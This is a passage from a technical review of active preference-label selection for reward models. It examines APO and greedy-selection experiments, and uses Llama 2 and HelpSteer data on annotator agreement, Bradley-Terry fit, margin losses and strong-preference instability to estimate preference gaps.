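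| Reward difference | Pairs available | Pairs in the training pool |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 | 2,500 |
| Above 3 | about 3,300 | 1,000 |

Close pairs made up 43 percent of the available data but 56 percent of the training pool. Das and colleagues explain that they built the pool to show the importance of careful selection, and that random sampling is more likely to do badly there. The sorting also left out pairs in which the reward model preferred the rejected answer by more than 1, the strongest disagreements between the annotators and the reward model.

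APO again gave more accurate reward models with the same number of labels, and its final language model won about 60 percent of comparisons on 2,000 test prompts. These comparisons were judged by the same reward model that had sorted the training data. The experiment shows that APO can beat random selection on a pool that suits it, but not how large the advantage would be on the original data.

APO's theorem is about the loss on the worst prompt, which neither experiment measures. Accuracy and win rates are averages, so they would hardly change if a model failed badly on one prompt in a thousand.

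### Selecting pairs by the sign of the preference

Zhao and Jun compared their greedy algorithm with APO, random selection and three other methods. Uncertainty sampling labels the pair whose estimated reward difference is closest to zero. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that together reveal the most about the reward weights. Selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and labels those whose better answer is not yet clear.

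Zhao and Jun used the same Anthropic dataset, but without selecting pairs by difficulty. A frozen Gemma model turned each answer into a list of features. The learner fitted only a linear reward on those features and requested labels in batches of 50. Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs with different splits of the data.

The greedy algorithm had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended almost as accurate as the greedy algorithm. These results fit the greedy formula, which favours pairs with wide confidence intervals and small estimated differences. At first most estimates are poor, so it helps to label pairs with wide intervals. Later, the learner gains more from pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

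Each pair in this dataset has one fixed verdict, so repeating a query always returns the same answer. The experiment therefore cannot show how many repeated comparisons it would take to resolve a near-tie. Noisy verdicts also limit the accuracy that any model can reach. On pairs where readers split 52 to 48, even a model that always predicts the majority choice will disagree with the recorded verdict 48 percent of the time.

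A second test comes closer to measuring simple regret. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Zhao and Jun generated eight answers with another language model and used each learner's reward model to select one. They then scored the selected answers with two larger reward models. The greedy algorithm outperformed all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design.

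They report this advantage as a percentage of what the other method gains over picking an answer at random. An improvement of 0.02 in the score is therefore 2 percent if the other method gains 1.0, but 20 percent if it gains only 0.1. One could compute simple regret from the existing scores by subtracting the chosen answer's score from the highest score among the eight answers.

### Easy and hard pairs in one pool

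Zhao and Jun tested their main algorithm, the one with the general theorem, on 100 simulated pairs with 15 features and known rewards. The better response would win 65 to 73 percent of duels in 60 easy pairs, but only 51 to 52 percent in the other 40. Of these labelling experiments, only this one deliberately includes both large and small gaps and uses noisy answers.

The algorithm had certified more pairs than any of the five alternatives after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000. A pair is certified when its estimated reward difference is larger than the estimated uncertainty. The measure favours the algorithm, because the algorithm is designed to meet this condition, and doesn't show whether the certified winner is the true one.

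Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It concentrated on the 40 hard pairs, whose features varied little, and learned almost nothing about the features that distinguish the easy pairs. Many easy pairs therefore remained uncertified. ADPO also selects pairs by the size of the estimated difference alone, so it could fail in the same way on such data.

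The algorithm in this experiment differs from the one in the theorem. It begins with 75 labels, whereas the theorem's formula would require about 6.5 million for this pool at a failure probability of 5 percent. It also keeps all its labels, although the proof requires a fresh set at the end. The good result is evidence for the general idea of directing labels to undecided pairs, but the proof does not guarantee this result.

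The experiment also uses the same two groups of gaps throughout. To test the predicted number of labels, one would have to shrink the gaps of the hard pairs in steps and record how many labels the algorithm needs at each one. If halving these gaps roughly quadrupled the number of labels, this would support the theory.

### Measuring either rate on a language model

None of the language-model experiments measures the loss from responses shown during learning, so they cannot support or contradict regret of order √T or log T / Δ. They give only indirect evidence about simple regret, because accuracy, win rates and benchmark scores do not measure how much reward the final model loses. Better accuracy at a single labelling budget could come from better coverage, adapting to the gaps, or both.

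A direct test would not need new human labels, because a reward model can act as the annotator, as in the second experiment by Das and colleagues, but with noise added to its choices. If its scores for two answers differ by s, it would choose the higher-scoring one with probability σ(c × s), where the experimenter sets c. For a difference of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 62 percent of comparisons at c = 0.5 and 88 percent at c = 2. Changing c therefore changes every preference gap without changing the prompts, answers or scores.

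The experimenter could then compute both kinds of regret exactly, using the eight scored answers per prompt that Zhao and Jun used. For cumulative regret, the learner would choose two of the eight answers in each round, and the experimenter would add up their losses. For simple regret, the learner would collect n comparisons and then pick one answer per prompt. Repeating this for many values of c and n would show whether the loss falls exponentially when the gaps are large, and whether the highest loss at each n falls like 1/√n. With frozen features and a linear reward, each run would take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, which would also reveal rare failures.

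## Measurements of gaps in human judgements

The gaps in human judgements are unknown, unlike those in a simulation, which the experimenter sets. Existing datasets also have too few verdicts per pair to estimate the gaps directly. Measuring a win probability with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 400 verdicts on the same pair, while the most carefully labelled datasets below have three to five. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from how strongly annotators say they prefer an answer, how often they agree, and how often a reward model predicts their choice.

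### Graded labels

Some developers ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes over a million comparisons, each graded as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA later collected several verdicts per pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and rounded the result:

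| Overall verdict | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No overall preference | 22% |
| One answer slightly better | 33% |
| One answer better or much better | 45% |

Annotators could not vote for a tie, so a pair had no overall preference only if they chose different sides. The table leaves out the 10 percent of tasks on which even the three most similar verdicts were more than two points apart. With those included, about 60 percent of tasks ended in wide disagreement, no overall preference, or only a slight preference.

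The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has 40,476 pairs and uses specialist annotators for science, programming and languages other than English. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that verdicts on general, scientific and programming prompts cluster around "better", while those on multilingual prompts cluster around no preference. They suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. But a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the company that supplied the others may have trained them to give stronger judgements. In that case, the same two answers could receive different grades depending on which company's annotators compared them.

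A small difference in grades can also correspond to a large gap. If every reader finds summary A slightly better than summary B, A wins every duel and the gap is 0.5, the largest possible. The HelpSteer2 data suggest that this matters in practice, since annotators showed an overall preference in 45.5 percent of the cases where two answers had received the same helpfulness score.

### Accuracy by grade

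*Llama 2* also breaks down the accuracy of its reward models by grade. Meta trained one model on helpfulness and another on safety, and these are their accuracies on test pairs of their own kind:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
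| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall accuracies limit how common each grade can be. At most a third of the helpfulness pairs were "significantly better", because a larger share would have raised overall accuracy above 63.2 percent even if all the other pairs were in the lowest grade. By the same reasoning, at most a quarter of the safety pairs were "significantly better" and at least a tenth were "negligibly better or unsure".

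A model's accuracy also puts a lower limit on the average gap. Always predicting the majority's choice matches individual verdicts with probability ½ + Δ, and no model can do better. The average gap over all helpfulness pairs is therefore at least about 0.13.

The true average could be much larger, because reward models also make mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error. The model they had trained on English data chose the correct answer 84.6 percent of the time when both answers were concise, but 59.8 percent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Low accuracy may therefore reflect a model's bias toward long answers rather than a near-tie between the answers.

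### From agreement to a gap

Agreement between annotators does not depend on a reward model. Suppose two people judge a pair independently and each prefers the better answer with probability p. They agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2Δ²

If annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, and p is the same for every pair, p is about 0.84. The preference gap is then 0.34, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.65 under Bradley-Terry.

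The assumption that p is constant matters a great deal. Over a varied set of pairs, the agreement rate determines only the average of Δ², and very different sets can have the same average:

| Set of pairs | Two annotators agree | Three annotators agree | Four annotators split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has p = 0.84 | 73% | 60% | 11% |
| Half have p = 0.95, half have p = 0.67 | 73% | 60% | 15% |
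| 46% are certain, 54% are coin flips | 73% | 60% | 20% |

A gap-dependent bound would help a learner with the set in the top row but not with the one in the bottom row, where more than half of the pairs have no gap. Adding a third annotator does not help tell the sets apart, because the chance that all three agree depends only on the same average of Δ². The chance that all annotators agree begins to differ between the sets when there are four.

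Most papers report Cohen's kappa instead of an agreement rate. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. (It is unrelated to the curvature constant κ.) When annotators choose between two options that are equally popular overall, 73 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

The raw verdicts in HelpSteer2 have a kappa of 0.489. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389, calculated from the helpfulness scores in the same project, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. These values do not convert directly into gaps, because the paper uses a version of kappa that takes into account how strongly each annotator prefers a response. This kappa is lower when two people both prefer A, one slightly and one strongly, even though they would agree in a duel.

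### Why these figures are not Δ

The Δ in the theorems is the gap between the best response and its rivals, whereas annotators compare two sampled answers. In HelpSteer3, the two answers to a prompt came from two different models out of 17, which included models with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. Such data often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, while a learner near the end of training has to choose between several good answers. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two randomly chosen answers differ by 0.33 on average. The best two of ten differ by 0.09 on average, and the best two of a hundred by 0.01.

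Agreement rates also combine each person's inconsistency with lasting differences between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators had preferred different answers, and concluded that over 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a 53-word or a 356-word answer was the better response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and neither side was wrong. Differences over length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 percent. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

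The theorems cover both kinds of disagreement as long as each duel goes to a randomly chosen person, but a small gap means something different in each case. If every reader wavers between two summaries and the gap is 0.05, either summary will do. The gap is also 0.05 if 55 percent of readers firmly want the short summary and 45 percent the long one. A policy that always writes the short one then has no regret, although it disappoints almost half of its readers. If an assistant learned each reader's taste separately, the gap for each reader would be 0.5.

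Filtering can also make preferences look clearer than they are. The kappa for HelpSteer2 rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped the pairs with the widest disagreements. It reached 0.878 when they also removed pairs without an overall preference. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 was also computed from the three most similar verdicts. Keeping only the most similar verdicts can produce agreement from noise. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so the three most similar verdicts are unanimous even though the gap is zero.

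### The fit of Bradley-Terry, and cycles

The conversion from a preference gap to a reward gap assumes Bradley-Terry, and so do most of the bounds for reward models. A dataset with two answers per prompt cannot test this assumption prompt by prompt, because some difference in reward reproduces any win probability. With three answers, the model makes a prediction that can fail:

log-odds(A beats C) = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C)

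The Bradley-Terry model can mispredict preferences when people hold firm differences of opinion. Suppose 70 percent of readers rank A above B above C and the other 30 percent rank them in reverse. A beats B in 70 percent of comparisons, and B beats C equally often, so Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 84 percent of the time. A actually beats C 70 percent of the time, because the same 70 percent of readers favour the higher-ranked item in every pair.

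When readers disagree, there may be no Condorcet winner, and then the gap Δ is undefined. If a third of readers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every reader is consistent.

The HelpSteer datasets cannot contain a cycle of this kind because they have only two answers per prompt. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) acknowledge that human preferences may be non-transitive, but they do not analyze this case or estimate how often it occurs. The search dataset without a Condorcet winner, mentioned earlier, shows that comparisons of ranking methods can lack a single best option, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with answers from language models.

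If Bradley-Terry rewards captured how people divide, a reward model should assign similar rewards to two answers when annotators are split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer with the higher reward an average win probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed, and still 0.66 when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual verdict reduced these figures to 0.67 and 0.58.

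They then checked whether small reward differences identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random disputed pair above a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

This is good evidence that a standard reward model's confidence does not indicate the human gap. It is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry assumption, because a model may fail to generalize to new prompts even when the assumption is correct. Either explanation is a problem for ADPO, which requests labels for pairs with small estimated differences, because the estimated difference is a poor guide to whether people are divided.

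### Training losses that use the strength of a preference

The ordinary log-loss treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. *Llama 2* adds a margin m, which is larger for stronger grades:

loss = − log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

With the margin m, the loss becomes small only when the rewards differ by more than m. Meta found that this improved the accuracy of the helpfulness model, especially on clearly different answers. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that another margin-based method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-7B-chat from 71.68 to 71.95 percent on one test set and from 77.69 to 78.34 percent on another.

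Adding a margin to the loss changes how reward differences relate to win probabilities. If A wins 73 percent of its comparisons with B, ordinary log-loss gives a reward difference of about 1. With a margin of 1 on every comparison, the best-fitting difference is about 1.64, which would correspond to a win probability of 84 percent. This does no harm when a system only ranks answers, but it distorts the KL-regularized optimum.

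Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiply the loss by the grade instead:

loss = − m × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A "much better" verdict then counts like three "slightly better" ones. If wins by either side have the same average grade, the fitted difference stays at 1. They compared the three losses on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of 2,985 pairs for testing reward models:

| Loss | New reward model | Model first trained on helpfulness scores |
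|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplied by grade | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Multiplying by the grade did best in both columns, but its lead of about one point is only around twice the standard error of a single score.

Grades take annotators extra effort. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, therefore compute the margin from the model's own predictions, for dialogues in which it plays a fictional character. The margin is how much more predictable the preferred reply is to the model than the rejected one. A pair with a positive margin has more influence on training. If the rejected reply is more predictable, the margin is negative and the pair counts for less, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

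Fang and colleagues report a 13 percent improvement over ordinary Bradley-Terry training in ranking such replies. But their margin measures the model's confidence, not how clearly people prefer one reply, so it can also weaken the effect of a correct label that contradicts the model. Because the formula adds up surprise over all the words, a long rejected reply raises the margin whatever its quality.

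Zhang, Wang and colleagues address ambiguity more directly, with a model that learns from all the individual verdicts and predicts an average reward and a variance for each answer. A predicted difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as Bradley-Terry, with 66.4 against 66.3 percent on MultiPref. Its ability to identify disputed pairs was modest, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but it could still save labels, because a learner that recognizes a pair as divisive can stop collecting verdicts on it.

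### Very strong preferences

Large gaps make it easy to learn which answer wins, but they can make predictions for other pairs unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli consider a dataset in which A beats C 99 percent of the time, C beats B 2 percent of the time, and nobody compares A with B. Bradley-Terry infers the missing preference from the other two. Suppose one fitted model gives A a 98.01 percent chance against C and another gives it 99.99 percent. The first then predicts that A beats B 50 percent of the time, and the second predicts 99.5 percent. (The paper prints 96 percent for the second, but its own formula gives 99.5.)

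The instability arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at high win probabilities, so the reward difference rises from 3.9 to 9.2 as the win probability goes from 98.01 to 99.99 percent. Ordinary amounts of data cannot distinguish these two probabilities, since even at 98.01 percent A has a 13 percent chance of winning a hundred duels in a row. Fitted reward models do produce large values. The best model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave the answers in RewardBench rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. Those answers belong to different prompts, so the range for a single prompt may be narrower, but even a difference of 10 corresponds to a win probability of 99.995 percent.

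Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, one animal beat a second in 99 percent of their comparisons, while the second beat the third in anything from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of five points. The training data never compared the first animal with the third. Small changes in the data could swing the trained model's preference for one animal over another from near 0 to near 1. Not all the swings occurred where the theory predicted, and they suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training contributed.

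They conclude that a developer must either accept this instability or weaken the strongest preferences. Comparing closely matched answers directly would also help, because the model would no longer have to infer a small difference from two large, uncertain ones. Rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive as well, but they cost more to collect.

### The share of prompts with small gaps

Annotators often disagree, but disagreement alone does not show how many gaps are small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11 and 15 percent of pairs, respectively, at least one annotator on each side considered their choice significantly better.

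Ties and grades aside, four annotators would disagree on 39 percent of pairs either if every pair had a gap of 0.38 or if 45 percent of pairs had no gap and the rest were unanimous. The share of sampled pairs with no gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to 45 percent, or somewhat higher given the pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded.

The lower end of this range is implausible because it would require almost the same gap on every pair. The Llama 2 accuracies range from 55 to 94 percent depending on the grade, and many HelpSteer2 verdicts are close to neutral. Near-ties should also be more common between the best and second-best answers than between two sampled answers. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sampled answers differ by less than 0.02 on 4 percent of prompts, while the best two of ten differ by less than 0.02 on 18 percent.

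Both figures are far above the 0.3 percent at which near-ties cancelled the advantage of AURORA's gap-dependent bound in the earlier example with ten responses and a million prompts. They are only illustrations because they depend on an assumed spread of rewards, but a uniform gap across all prompts looks very unlikely. A better estimate would need several strong answers to each prompt, comparisons between the top answers, and at least four unfiltered verdicts on every pair.
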